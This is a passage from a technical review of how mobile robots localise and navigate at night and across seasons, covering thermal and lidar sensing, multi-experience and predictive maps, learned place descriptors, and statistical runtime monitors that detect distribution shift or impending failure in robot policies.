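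A robot can avoid some effects of darkness by using a thermal camera, which does not need visible light because it records the infrared radiation that objects emit according to their temperature. *Lights Out* (2026) describes a drone that finds its position at night from thermal images alone. Its designers first build a 3D map with labelled surfaces and use pairs of thermal and colour images to train a network to assign the same kinds of label to thermal images. In flight, the drone looks for the position where the labels in its thermal image best match those in the map. The labels serve as the invariant feature because a roof can be given the same label in thermal and colour images even though it looks very different in each.

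*Tracking the Invisible* (2026) cites a navigation system that combined thermal and visible images in training and performed about as well in low light as colour cameras do by day. In *Dynamic-Dark SLAM* (2025), Sakai, Tanaka and colleagues could track people equally well in bright and dark scenes, but they note that individuals are hard to tell apart in thermal images. They also had little thermal training data. *ThermalDiffusion* (2025) tries to relieve this shortage by generating thermal images from ordinary ones. Thermal images also vary with the time of day, because a wall warmed by the afternoon sun cools overnight.

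Lidar measures distances by timing the reflections of its own laser pulses, so it works in complete darkness. But smoke and dust can weaken or corrupt those reflections. *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (2026) describes an underground robot that therefore carries both lidar and radar, and switches to radar when the lidar becomes unreliable.

Both sensors recognise places by their shape, so they have trouble where the surroundings have few distinct shapes. On the varied roads of *Boreas Road Trip* (2026), lidar localisation failed in over 33% of driving sequences and radar localisation in over 26%, although both did very well in suburbs and industrial areas. These rates don't show which sensor is better, because the lidar system estimated its position in three dimensions and the radar system in only two. The patrol robot's lidar might have as much trouble on an open lawn as its camera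 has in the dark.

Snow changes the shape of the ground. *RadGeoLoc* (2026) compares radar readings with satellite images and found no measurable difference between sun and snow on one route. But on two off-road routes, it failed in all three runs with half a metre or more of snow, and its developers suggest that the snow had changed the structure of the scene. *Toward Teach and Repeat Across Seasonal Deep Snow Accumulation* (2025) reports similar trouble in a northern forest, where a robot repeated paths taught 4, 44 and 113 days earlier. Near snow banks, the robot's lidar and radar both matched features that did not exist, and the researchers concluded that such a robot needs to combine several kinds of sensor.

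## Maps that store and predict several appearances of a place

If a robot's map stores how each place looks both by day and at night, the robot can match its current image to the version that fits. It then does not need features that look the same at noon and at midnight. Krajník (2018) reports in *Long-Term Autonomy of Mobile Robots in Changing Environments* that his group's robot could not use one map for both day and night because the surroundings looked so different. After monthly test runs over a year, the group concluded that two maps, one for summer and one for winter, should be enough for use in daylight.

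A robot that stores several versions of a place has to decide when to add a new one and which one to use. Both decisions depend on the matching the robot uses to steer, because failed matches are the first sign that a map is out of date.

### How matched features steer the robot

A teach-and-repeat robot matches its stored features to those in the current image and steers by the most common horizontal shift between them. Halodová and colleagues describe this as a vote in which each matched pair counts once. The robot can find the right shift even when many of the matches are wrong, as they often are when the light has changed.

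Suppose the patrol robot finds 60 pairs. In 25 of them, the feature has moved 10 to 14 pixels to the right, and the other 35 shifts are scattered over several hundred pixels. The robot takes the shift to be about 12 pixels and turns right, even though most of its matches are wrong. The vote fails if the wrong matches agree with one another, as they may along a fence of identical posts, or if so few matches are correct that a chance group of wrong ones outnumbers them.

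If the camera has a focal length of 600 pixels, a shift of 12 pixels can have two causes. The robot may be pointing 12/600 = 0.02 radians (1.1°) too far left, or it may be pointing the right way but standing 0.2 m left of the path, with the matched features 10 m ahead. The robot can't distinguish these cases using only the shift, but it should turn right in both. In the second case, the turn brings it back to the path.

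The robot can also use the vote to rate its map. Pairs that agree with the winning shift count as correct matches, other pairs count as incorrect, and some stored features have no match. This needs no human labelling, but if the vote is wrong, all the ratings are wrong too.

### Saving a new experience when the old ones fail

In *Practice Makes Perfect?*, Churchill and Newman (2012) had a car store a new version of a place only when the existing versions stopped working. The car used a pair of cameras for visual odometry, which estimates the car's movement between images and the 3D positions of landmarks around it. A saved stretch of this output is called an experience. On later drives, each nearby experience has its own program, called a localiser, that estimates the car's position in it. A localiser counts as lost if it finds fewer than 5% of the landmarks it searches for, or if its estimate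 of the car's latest movement differs from the visual odometry by more than 15%.

When fewer than N localisers succeed, the car starts saving a new experience, and it stops once N succeed again. With N = 1, it saves only where every localiser has failed. A higher N guards against errors by a single localiser but uses more storage. On its first night, a patrol robot with N = 1 would save new experiences along dark stretches, but perhaps not beside a building whose own lights make it look much as it does by day.

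Churchill and Newman kept the experiences separate and recorded only which parts of them show the same place. They identified these parts from moments when the car had found its position in several experiences at once. Merging the experiences into one map would have required the car to match a tree's features in summer to the same tree's features in winter, which is the problem they wanted to avoid.

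The tests covered 53 drives round a science park, totalling 37 km over three months. When the car had only one earlier drive to use, it failed to find its position on 65.8% of the route on average. No single drive was a particularly good guide to the others. When the car could use all its earlier experiences, the share of each drive that it had to save fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of drives.

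There were two large exceptions. On drives 35 to 38, the car met dusk, light rain and standing water for the first time and had to save a large share of the route again. The second exception came when the car took a new road. Dusk was the darkest condition that Churchill and Newman describe, so these drives don't show how many experiences a robot needs at night.

Some places also needed far more experiences than others. A car park looked different every day because the cars had moved. On a road under trees, the sun cast intricate shadows that rarely recurred. Cloudy drives soon needed few new experiences, but sunny drives kept needing some, probably because of these shadows.

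### Choosing which experiences to try

Each stored experience gives the robot more matching to do. Churchill and Newman's car averaged 53 milliseconds per image on familiar roads, but its computer could run 16 processes at once. Linegar, Churchill and Newman (2015), in *Work Smart, Not Hard*, found that a robot with only two processor cores performed worse as its map grew. It had time to try matching each image to only a few experiences, and many of those were from the wrong conditions.

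Deleting old experiences would limit how many a robot has to try, but it can't easily tell an outdated experience from one that will be useful again. Linegar and colleagues give the example of deleting every rainy experience after two dry weeks. They kept all the experiences and chose which ones the robot tries first, using a record of which stored images it had matched one after another on earlier drives.

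Suppose the patrol robot has just matched a night image of the bench, and its map contains a day image and a night image of the gate ahead. On eight earlier laps it went from this image of the bench to the night image of the gate, and it never went to the day image. The method adds one to each count, so that a new image always has some chance, and divides by the total:

night image: (8 + 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.9

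day image: (0 + 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.1

The robot then adjusts these values using its most recent attempts. It raises an image's value if earlier laps link that image to ones that have just matched, and lowers the value if they link it to ones that have just failed to match. The robot tries the images with the highest values first. This way, it learns that night images belong together without any label for night, and the same method works for rain.

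Linegar and colleagues tested the method on 206 km of recordings from in and around Oxford, all made between 7 am and 7 pm. They counted a failure whenever the robot travelled more than 10 m without a match. With two processor cores, the new order made failure up to five times less likely than trying the nearest stored images first, and it did about as well as the older order did with four. The ranking never took more than half a millisecond.

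In *Continually Improving Large Scale Long Term Visual Navigation of a Vehicle*, Churchill and Newman added a process that runs after a drive and looks for further links between the car's experiences.

### Updating a map without copying its errors

A robot can also keep a single map and update it as the surroundings change. The simplest way is to replace the whole map with the latest images after every run. But the robot never follows the path perfectly, so the new images include its small steering errors. Each run adds more, and the map slowly drifts away from the path that the operator taught. Halodová and colleagues call this a "photocopy of a photocopy", a description they borrow from earlier field tests.

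If each copy adds a random error of about 3 pixels, the typical error after 100 runs is 3 × √100 = 30 pixels. For features 10 m away and a focal length of 600 pixels, that puts the robot half a metre off the path. A constant error of 1 pixel to the left on every run would add up to 100 pixels. Another group kept errors from building up from copy to copy by measuring each new experience against the original taught run.

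Halodová and colleagues reduced the drift by replacing only a few features at a time. Each feature's score rises by one after a correct match and falls by one after an incorrect one. In the version that worked best, each local map supplied 500 features, and the robot replaced the lowest-scoring 5% after each run. If only 5% of the map takes on the new 3-pixel error each time, the map's average error after 100 runs is about 1.5 pixels instead of 30. This is a rough estimate, since it ignores which features the vote uses.

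When choosing which new features to add, the robot picks those least similar to any feature already in the map, because they are less likely to cause a wrong match. This worked significantly better than choosing at random. The robot changes only its map, not the program that computes the features.

In the best version, a feature keeps its score when the robot finds no match for it. If the robot subtracted a point each time, a robot that works both day and night would lose useful features. A lit window, for example, has nothing to match by day, so it would soon have one of the lowest scores and the robot would remove it from the map before evening. Because unmatched features keep their scores, the robot mainly removes features that mislead it.

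If the robot replaces 5% of the features per run, it needs at least 20 runs to replace the whole map. That is fast enough if it keeps driving through dusk, when each lap looks only slightly different from the last. If it parks at 4 pm and starts again at midnight, most of its map may be useless. If the vote then settles on a wrong shift, the robot adds 25 features in the wrong positions, all off by the same amount, so they will support one another in later votes.

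### Predicting which features will be visible

A score treats every run alike, whatever the time. Frequency Map Enhancement, or FreMEn, instead treats a feature's visibility as something that changes over time, often in a regular cycle. Krajník describes this as replacing fixed probabilities with functions of time. For each feature, the program fits an average plus a few cosines:

p(t) = p₀ + a₁ cos(2π(t − τ₁)/T₁) + a₂ cos(2π(t − τ₂)/T₂) + …

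Here p(t) is the predicted probability that the feature is visible at time t, and p₀ is its average visibility. Each cosine has a period T (such as 24 hours), a peak time τ, and an amplitude a, which is larger when visibility varies more over that period.

The data for each feature is a list of times, each marked 1 if the feature was visible and 0 if not. According to Hanheide in *Long-Term Autonomy*, the program fits a model to this record by using a Fourier transform to measure how strongly the record varies at each possible period, then keeping only the strongest periods. The model takes up little memory because a few numbers replace the whole record.

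Suppose the patrol robot has made equal numbers of runs at midnight, 6 am, noon and 6 pm. The texture of one tree's bark was visible on 10%, 50%, 90% and 50% of them. The average is 0.5. A daily cosine that peaks at noon has the values −1, 0, 1 and 0 at these times, and its amplitude is twice the average product of visibility and cosine:

a = 2 × (−0.1 + 0 + 0.9 + 0)/4 = 0.4

The prediction is therefore 0.5 + 0.4 cos(2π(t − 12)/24), with t in hours. It gives 0.9 at noon, 0.78 at 9 am and 0.1 at midnight. A static average would give 0.5 throughout.

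Suppose a local map holds 500 features like this one and 500 with the opposite pattern, such as lit windows, and the robot has time to match only 500. All 1,000 have the same average visibility, so a robot that relies on averages has no reason to prefer either kind. If it picks at random, about 250 of its features will be visible at any hour. If it uses the predictions, it loads the bark at noon and the windows at midnight, and about 450 will be visible each time. It also makes fewer wrong matches, because any match for a feature that isn't visible is wrong.

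Krajník, Pulido Fentanes and colleagues applied the same idea to maps made without camera features. They divided the floor into a grid and predicted the probability that each cell would be occupied. Their robot could then generate a map for the time it planned to drive.

### Eight strategies over three months

Around 2019, Halodová and colleagues compared this kind of prediction with seven other ways of managing a map, using their three months of recordings from the Czech park.

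| Strategy | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Static | Keeps the map from the teaching run |
| Latest | Replaces all features after every run |
| Aggressive | Replaces features that matched incorrectly or not at all |
| Strict | Replaces only features that matched incorrectly |
| Summary | Removes incorrect features and adds 10% of the new ones |
| Multiple | Saves another map of a place when too few features match |
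| Score-based | Replaces the features with the lowest scores |
| FreMEn | Predicts each score for the present hour and loads the highest |

The FreMEn version here predicts each feature's matching score rather than just whether it will be visible, so it also favours features that have been reliable at a given hour over ones that are visible but easily confused. It deletes features based on their average score over time, so a feature that is useful only at night may stay in the map.

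The researchers ran each strategy on the recorded images and compared the calculated shifts with shifts that people had marked by hand. FreMEn had the smallest errors, followed by the score-based map. The latest map did surprisingly badly. Halodová and colleagues attributed this to drift, made worse by blurred images on sharp turns, a slow computer and an inexpensive camera. The drift became obvious only after many runs, so it could easily have gone unnoticed in a short trial.

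Three of the strategies also steered the robot while it collected the images. Static maps failed when day turned to night, but the score-based map guided the robot through sessions that began in the late afternoon and ended after dark. FreMEn was not among the three, so its first-place ranking is based only on replayed images. In a replay, a wrong shift doesn't move the robot off the path, so it doesn't make later images harder to match. All the images came from one short path, where repeated runs gave the program plenty of data for each feature.

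### Changes that a clock cannot predict

Prediction helps only with changes that repeat. *Superpixel-based Appearance Change Prediction for Long-Term Navigation Across Seasons* (Neubert, Sünderhauf and Protzel, 2015) describes a related method based on the observation that changes in a scene are "in part systematic". Other changes are not systematic, such as where visitors park in Churchill and Newman's car park, and a cosine cannot predict them.

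Rain is a similar case. If puddles appear on 30% of days at no regular interval, the best prediction is a probability of about 0.3 of seeing their features on any day, which is too low when it rains and too high when it doesn't. A robot that chooses experiences based on recent matches can do better, because after matching a few rainy images it will try other rainy images first, whatever the date. But it needs at least one recent match to do this, whereas a prediction is available before the robot sets off.

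Even day and night don't follow the clock exactly. In Czechia, the sun sets after 9 pm in late June and at about 4 pm in mid-December. A robot that fitted its daily cosines in summer would load daytime features at 6 pm in December, two hours after sunset. Adding a yearly cosine would help only partly, because it would lower the winter prediction by the same amount at noon as at 6 pm. For features that depend on daylight, the height of the sun might be a better input than the time of day, though lamps on a timer do follow the clock.

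On a first visit, the robot has no observations to fit a function to. If the patrol robot has only ever driven at noon, the bark has been visible on 90% of its runs and the data show no daily cycle. The fitted function is then a constant 0.9, so the robot predicts a 90% chance of seeing the bark at midnight too. Its map also contains no lit windows to load instead. Experience-based navigation has the same limitation, because it can save what the first night looks like but can't use it until the second.

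A robot that lacks experience of a route can use the experience of other robots that have already driven it. Gadd and Newman (2016) studied fleets of vehicles that share and update one another's experiences. A vehicle new to the route could then use another vehicle's night images on its first night, but some vehicle must first have driven the route in the dark.

### Maps with learned descriptors

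Descriptors from neural networks can also help a robot on its first night in a place, because a network can learn about changes of light from images of other places. In *Fast and Robust Teach-and-Repeat Navigation Using MixVPR Visual Place Recognition*, Truhlařík, Pivoňka and Přeučil (2026) built MixTaR, a teach-and-repeat system that uses such descriptors. They come from the MixVPR network, which other researchers had trained on street images from many cities.

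MixTaR first compares the descriptor of the current image with those of the stored images. It then estimates the robot's position by combining the best matches with the distance travelled, using a set of sample positions along the path, and picks the stored image nearest to that estimate. It still steers by a vote on the horizontal shift, but the features used in the vote now come from an inner layer of the network. This layer divides each image into a 20 by 20 grid and describes each cell with 1,024 numbers.

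The table shows the percentage of correct shifts on recorded images. A shift counts as correct if it lies between the values for a point 5 m away and a point infinitely far away. BearNav2 is a successor to the software that Krajník and colleagues ran in the park. SIFT is an older, hand-designed type of feature.

| System | Outdoors, day | Outdoors, night | Indoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BearNav2 with SIFT | 99 | 33 | 81 |
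| BearNav2 with a neural network | 99 | 90 | 79 |
| SSM-Nav | 88 | 74 | 68 |
| SSM-Nav2 | 100 | 96 | 83 |
| MixTaR | 100 | 99 | 85 |

Learned features made almost no difference to BearNav2 by day, but they raised its score from 33% to 90% at night. MixTaR did slightly better still and was faster than SSM-Nav2, taking about 65 milliseconds per image against 283 on the same robot. Truhlařík and colleagues do not say whether the night images had to match a map from the day, so the 99% may not apply to a robot that has trained only in daylight.

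In a laboratory lit only from the corridors, MixTaR followed a 28 m path with an average deviation of 21 cm, compared with 12 cm in normal light. BearNav2 with a neural network was more precise (7 cm in dim light), mainly because it repeats the speeds from the teaching run, but unlike MixTaR it can't start from an arbitrary point on the path. Outdoors, MixTaR completed a 150 m path on a university campus, but the researchers report no outdoor run at night.

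Even with learned descriptors, a robot needs to store several appearances of a place. MixVPR's descriptors lost much of their accuracy in Kim and colleagues' tests when the map included images of other places in the same light as the query. A robot that adds night images for only half its path could therefore tend to locate itself in that half whenever it is dark. If it stores day and night images along the whole path, a preference for matching light does less harm, because the map also shows the correct place in that light. MixTaR's record of the distance travelled should also help by ruling out places too far along the path.

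CROSS, the system in *Change-Robust Online Topological Memory for Long-Term Relocalization and Semantic Navigation*, checks such matches more carefully. It stores colour images with depth measurements and links them into a network of places. When a stored image resembles the current one, CROSS calculates what the robot's position would be if the match were right. It keeps several such positions at once, drops those that don't fit the odometry, and updates the map only when one position has remained the most likely over many images. Like Churchill and Newman's car, it stores a new image when no stored image is similar enough.

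Finding a position in an old map from scratch proved hard in the tests. Each trial used 200 consecutive images and a map from a different recording, often from another time of day or another month. CROSS found the position to within 2 m in 35.3% of 735 indoor trials, and to within 5 m in 39.7% of 1,232 outdoor trials. Its overall rate was 38.4%, about twice that of the best existing system in the comparison (19.8%). When the map and the test came from the same recording, its rate was only 48.8%, so changed conditions explain only part of the failures.

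The success rate between day and night was substantially lower than these averages. A moving robot can try again, and if its attempts were independent, four with a 38% chance each would succeed at least once about 85% of the time. But attempts under the same dark trees are unlikely to be independent. In a separate test, a four-legged robot used CROSS to find objects indoors at a different time of day from the mapping run and succeeded in 7 of 10 trials. Two conventional mapping systems succeeded in 3 and 4, but ten trials are too few to measure the difference precisely.

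## Detecting that conditions have changed or that failure is near

On its first night, the patrol robot has no night images in its map, and its vote on the horizontal shift can settle on a wrong value without any sign of trouble. Designers can add a runtime monitor, a program that watches the robot and raises an alarm when its inputs or behaviour look unreliable. The alarm is useful only if it comes early enough for the robot to act on it and false alarms are rare.

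### Score, threshold and alarm rule

A monitor consists of a score, a threshold and an alarm rule. The score is a number that should rise when the robot is in trouble. For the patrol robot, it could be the share of stored features that have no correct match in the current image. The threshold is the highest score that still counts as normal. Designers set it using calibration data, which are recordings of the robot working properly. The alarm rule is the number of scores above the threshold needed to raise an alarm, such as one, or five in a row.

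Conformal calibration sets a threshold with a known false-alarm rate, whatever the distribution of the scores. Suppose the designers have 99 scores from normal operation and accept a false-alarm rate of 5%. They use the 95th smallest score as the threshold. If these scores and a new one from normal operation are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 scores is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It lies above the threshold only if its rank is between 96 and 100, which has a probability of 5%.

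With n calibration scores and a false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. A rate of 1% therefore needs at least 99 scores, and 0.1% needs at least 999. The rate is an average over all the calibration sets the designers might have collected. With one particular set of 99 scores, the true rate for a 5% target is typically between about 3% and 7%.

### From single frames to whole runs

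A camera running at 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. If 5% of normal frames raise an alarm, the robot gets 1,800 false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds. Reducing this to one an hour would take at least 35,999 calibration scores. Those scores would also have to be exchangeable, and successive camera frames are too alike for that.

One remedy is to require five high scores in a row. If frames were independent, such a run would occur by chance about once in 3.2 million frames, or once in 89 hours. In practice, runs occur far more often, because a puddle that raises the score in one frame usually raises it in the next ten.

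Waiting for more frames also delays the robot's reaction. At 2 m/s, the patrol robot can only just stop before a hole that its headlamp reveals 3 m ahead. Waiting for the fifth frame adds 0.4 seconds, so the robot would have to slow to about 1.7 m/s to stop in the same distance.

It is better to calibrate on whole runs, so that each run counts as one example. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of this kind for robot arms, called functional conformal prediction. The threshold at each moment of a run is the average score of successful runs at that moment plus a margin. For example, the patrol robot's average score might be 0.2 near the bench and 0.4 under the trees. The designers record the largest amount by which each of 99 further laps exceeds this average, and use the 95th smallest of these values as the margin. If the margin is 0.15, the threshold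 is 0.35 near the bench and 0.55 under the trees. At most 5% of normal laps will then raise any alarm, however many frames they contain.

This guarantee also requires exchangeability, this time between laps. It covers new laps in the same mix of conditions as the calibration laps, so calibrating by day gives no guarantee about false alarms at night.

### Changes in the input stream

The simplest check is whether the robot's inputs have changed. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) does this with a small neural network that receives two images in random order, one from earlier runs and one from the latest run, and predicts which is more recent. If conditions haven't changed, the images contain no clue to their order and any network will be right half the time, so a network that is right much more often shows that conditions have changed.

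The method randomly sets aside some of the earlier images and divides the rest into an older and a more recent group. The network learns to tell these two groups apart without human labels. After each new run, the method pairs one image from the run with one of the images set aside and records whether the network's prediction was right. It then adds the new image to the recent group and trains the network a little more, so the network can learn to recognise a change that was absent from the original data.

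The score after n runs, of which S were predicted correctly, is

M = eˢ / ((1 + e)/2)ⁿ

where the exponent s is the count S and e is about 2.718. M starts at 1. Each correct prediction multiplies it by 1.46 and each wrong one by 0.54. These two factors average 1, so if every prediction has a 50% chance of being right, the expected next value of M always equals its present value. Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale.

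The alarm goes off when M reaches 100. When there is nothing to detect, M behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1, bets at fair odds and stops on reaching 100. The expected amount stays at 1, so the chance of reaching 100, and therefore of a false alarm, is at most 1%. This is a case of Doob's inequality. The 1% limit applies to the whole period of operation rather than to each prediction, so false alarms don't accumulate as they do with a threshold for single frames.

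Luo and colleagues tested the method in a flight simulator on an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. The earlier data came from mornings and afternoons, and the new runs came from the evening, in chronological order. The method detected the change in all 100 trials, after 14.45 runs on average. An older martingale method took 161.18 runs on average and missed the change in 34 trials. With features from a pretrained network, the older method took 37.44 runs on average and missed the change once. In 300 trials without any change, the new method raised two false alarms (0.67%).

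An average of 14.45 is close to the fastest possible, because M reaches 100 only after 13 correct predictions in a row. The images from just after 5 pm still looked much like afternoon images to a person, so the network evidently picked up small differences.

In a hardware test, a small robot floating on a granite table had to dock at a visual target. After every run, the researchers placed another white strip over the target. The alarm came at run 21, and the robot first failed at run 30. Neither older method raised an alarm before the failure. The test covered only one sequence of runs, so it shows that a useful warning is possible but not how reliable it is.

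The guarantee covers only false alarms. Because log M equals S − 0.62n, M tends to grow only if the network is right more than 62% of the time. If it is right 80% of the time, the alarm takes about 26 runs on average. If it is right 60% of the time, M tends to shrink, and the alarm will probably never go off even though conditions have changed.

The method also suits gradual change better than sudden change. If the patrol robot spends the evening in its shed and starts at midnight, it must complete at least 13 laps in the dark before the alarm can go off. Luo and colleagues note that a fleet could gather the evidence faster, since each robot contributes a run, as long as the change doesn't make the robots fail at once. They don't intend the method to stop a robot mid-run, because a single strange image may be a rare event in unchanged conditions.

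### Changes that harm the task

If the park repaints its benches from green to red, new images will differ from old ones and a recency test will eventually raise an alarm, but the robot will steer as well as before. If the park instead resurfaces the path with gravel as dark as wet soil, the change in colour may be no bigger, but the robot finds holes by their darkness and will no longer be able to tell them from intact path. The designers would want an alarm only for the gravel.

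Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, therefore monitor how well the robot does its task. Every run gets a cost between 0 and 1, such as 0 for a successful grasp and 1 for a failed one. Their training method produces a policy together with an upper bound on its expected cost in the training conditions, which holds with a chosen probability such as 99%. If the average cost in n new runs exceeds the bound by τ, the probability of seeing an average that high without a harmful change is at most

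p = exp(−2nτ²)

Suppose the patrol robot's cost is 1 for each lap on which it leaves the path, and the bound is 0.1. If it leaves the path on 5 of 10 laps, τ is 0.4 and p is at most 0.041, so a monitor with a 5% limit raises an alarm. If it leaves the path on 4 of 10, p could be as high as 0.165, so the monitor doesn't raise one yet. Repainted benches don't raise the cost, so they are very unlikely to trigger an alarm.

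Farid and colleagues trained a robot arm in simulation to pick up mugs, with a bound of 0.1, and then gave it bowls. Their task-driven monitor detected the change after four bowls in simulation and three on a real arm. They also trained a drone to avoid obstacles and tested it on a new arrangement that was no harder. Two standard detectors based on the confidence of the policy's outputs reported a change in 100% and 98.6% of the test sets, while the task-driven monitor did so in 0.1%.

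The monitor tends not to raise an alarm when there is little evidence. When the real drone flew ten times through obstacles with narrower gaps, the monitor's confidence reached only 81%, below the 95% needed for an alarm. The monitor can also report that conditions are as easy as in training, or that the evidence is inconclusive.

This approach can raise an alarm only after the robot has done badly. The patrol robot in the example leaves the path five times first. Farid and colleagues suggest using predictions of how badly the robot will do instead, which would avoid these failures but make the monitor depend on the quality of the predictions.

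### Plans that contradict each other

A monitor can also check the policy's own output for signs of trouble. Many robot arms plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then plan again, so successive plans overlap. Suppose the patrol robot plans its next eight steps, drives four of them and makes a new plan. Both plans cover steps five to eight. If the old plan turns 10° left over those steps and the new one turns 10° right, the planned course has changed by 20° with little new information, which suggests that the policy's choice of action is uncertain.

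Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, uses this idea in one half of a monitor called Sentinel. This half measures how consistent the overlapping parts of successive plans are. It is meant to detect erratic behaviour and needs no examples of failure to learn from. A robot can also fail consistently, for instance by heading for the same wrong gap in every plan, so Sentinel's other half uses a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, to judge whether the task is progressing.

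The consistency check on its own is a fairly weak signal for some policies. When Park and colleagues tested it on OpenVLA, the vision-language-action model for robot arms, its balanced accuracy on familiar tasks was 66.5%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of failed and successful runs that a monitor classifies correctly, so guessing gives 50%. A score measuring how far the network's internal values lie from those of successful runs reached 75.8% on familiar tasks, but only 63.9% on tasks that were new to the monitor. A check by a large vision-language model can also be slow. Park and colleagues report that their monitor is more accurate than one such check and over 2,000 times as fast.

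### Probes on internal activations

When a neural network processes an image, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input and leaves the network unchanged. If the activations of a robot's policy differ between runs that go well and runs that are about to fail, a probe can learn to compute a risk score from them.

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, trained such probes on five simulated tasks. The arm succeeded in 57 of 100 episodes with normal images, but in only 17 with a black rectangle over part of the image. They tested whether a linear probe gave higher scores to the last 15 steps before a failure than to other steps of the failed episodes. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a random step near failure scores higher than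 a random other step, so 0.5 means guessing.

The best probe had an AUROC of 0.972. Measuring how much the arm's actions changed when the image shifted slightly gave 0.496, which is no better than chance. The probe's AUROC fell to 0.689 when the researchers applied it to images displaced by camera jitter.

The figure of 0.972 is probably too optimistic for a robot in use, because the probe's training and test episodes had the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. The probe may partly have learned to recognise those episodes. Mahato and Ren say that their results show a difference in hindsight and do not show that the probe can predict failure in new episodes.

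When failures are rare, even a probe with a high AUROC can give mostly false alarms, like the pedestrian detector in the country with few people on the streets. Mahato and Ren set the threshold so that 5% of steps with normal images would exceed it, and required two high scores in a row for a warning. The best probe still gave 3.32 warnings per episode with normal images. An episode lasted about 380 steps, so about 19 of them exceeded the threshold by design, which is the problem of per-frame calibration again. Some of the warnings may have been justified, since the arm often failed even with normal images.

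With the black rectangle in view, the same probe gave about ten warnings per episode, with a reported lead time of 182 steps before failure. But the probe had learned to recognise only the last 20 steps, and with so many warnings, one is likely to come early by chance. The lead time is therefore weak evidence that the probe detected the coming failure.

Mahato and Ren also report that none of 100 episodes with altered colours failed, although 43 of 100 with normal images did. This is hard to believe, because about 43 episodes should have failed even if the colour change was harmless. They do not explain the difference, so the result is poor evidence that the arm can cope with a change of colour.

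Training a probe is difficult partly because people usually label only whole runs. If the patrol robot drives well for four minutes and then hits a bench, an existing method, SAFE, labels every step of that lap as a failure. Park and colleagues instead train their monitor so that the highest score in a failed run exceeds the highest score in a successful one. During training, they also find the point where the score rises most sharply and push the scores after it above those before it. They report that this improved balanced accuracy by up to 11.7 percentage points over the best earlier classifier, with alarms close to the moment when people judged that the failure had begun.

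### Calibration when conditions change

A monitor's threshold can become wrong at nightfall for the same reason the policy can. Suppose the patrol robot's scores on good laps by day follow a bell curve with mean 0.40 and standard deviation 0.10. The threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is then about 0.56. If the mean on good laps rises to 0.50 at night because fewer features match, the false-alarm rate rises to 26%. If darkness instead lowers all scores by 0.10, false alarms almost disappear, but the monitor also misses many real failures it would have caught by day.

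Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *SAFECAST* by including changed conditions in the data. They start from SAFE, which puts a probe on the policy's activations and uses functional conformal prediction to set a threshold that varies over time. They then run the robot with extra objects in view and with reworded instructions, and use these runs to train the probe, calibrate the threshold, or both.

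The table shows the F1 score of each version under changed conditions, averaged over nominal false-alarm rates from 10% to 90%. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of alarms that are correct and R is the share of failures the monitor catches. π0-FAST is a variant of π0.

| Monitor | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, real arm | π0-FAST, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts failure | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
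| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Changed conditions in training only | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Changed conditions in calibration only | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Both (SAFECAST) | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST scored higher than SAFE in all four cases. But on the real arm with π0 (first row), a monitor that raised an alarm on every run would have had a higher F1 than any of the others, because about 58% of these runs failed. Such a monitor would be useless, since it would stop every successful run too.

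The scores at a single setting give a better idea of how many failures the monitors catch. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%, SAFE's F1 on the real arm with π0 was 0.17. If its alarms were right at least as often as guesses would be, it caught only about one failure in ten. SAFECAST's F1 was 0.30, which on the same assumption means it caught about one in five. In simulation with OpenVLA, SAFECAST's F1 was 0.94, so it caught at least 89% of failures, while SAFE caught at least 78%.

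Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not restore the conformal guarantee, so the true share of good runs that raise an alarm may be higher or lower than the nominal 10%. F1 does not measure how early an alarm comes.

More variety in the data did not always help either. The researchers collected simulated runs with different tabletops and lighting, including near-darkness, and with further kinds of rewording. Pooling these generally gave a lower F1 than using only the extra objects and simple rewordings, so adding dark scenes to the calibration data is not guaranteed to prepare a monitor for the night.

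### Two worlds that look the same

If two situations produce the same observations but call for different actions, a monitor that uses only those observations can't tell them apart, however good its scores and thresholds are.

A robot's camera may record the same images on dry gravel as on gravel under a film of clear ice, as long as the robot drives straight at a steady speed. The robot should slow down on the ice, though it can keep its speed on dry gravel.

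Call the worlds A and B. Suppose that the first observation has the same probabilities in both, and that after any given history of observations and actions, the next observation does too. The proof goes one step at a time:

1. The policy chooses its action from the observations so far. These have the same probabilities in A and B, so the action does too.
2. The next observation depends on the history in the same way in both worlds, so the longer history that includes it also has the same probabilities.
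3. By repeating these two steps, every history up to any time t is equally probable in A and B.
4. The monitor decides from this history whether to raise an alarm, so the probability of an alarm is the same in both.

If A is the normal world and the monitor has a 5% false-alarm rate there, it will detect B with a probability of exactly 5%, which is no better than raising alarms at random. The proof also covers Sentinel and activation probes, because the policy computes its plans and activations from the same observations. A larger network or more training data would not change this result.

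When the observations differ slightly, detection is possible but limited. The total variation distance between two worlds is the largest difference in any event's probability between them. The detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most this distance. If the distance is 0.1 for the images from one lap, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate can detect the change on at most 15% of laps.

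Small differences can still add up over time. If the robot's software discards the light level, it cannot determine from a single dark patch whether it is day or night. But in the earlier example, dark patches make up 19.4% of sections by day and 3.8% at night, so a monitor that counts them over a whole lap could detect this concept shift.

### What feedback on outcomes adds

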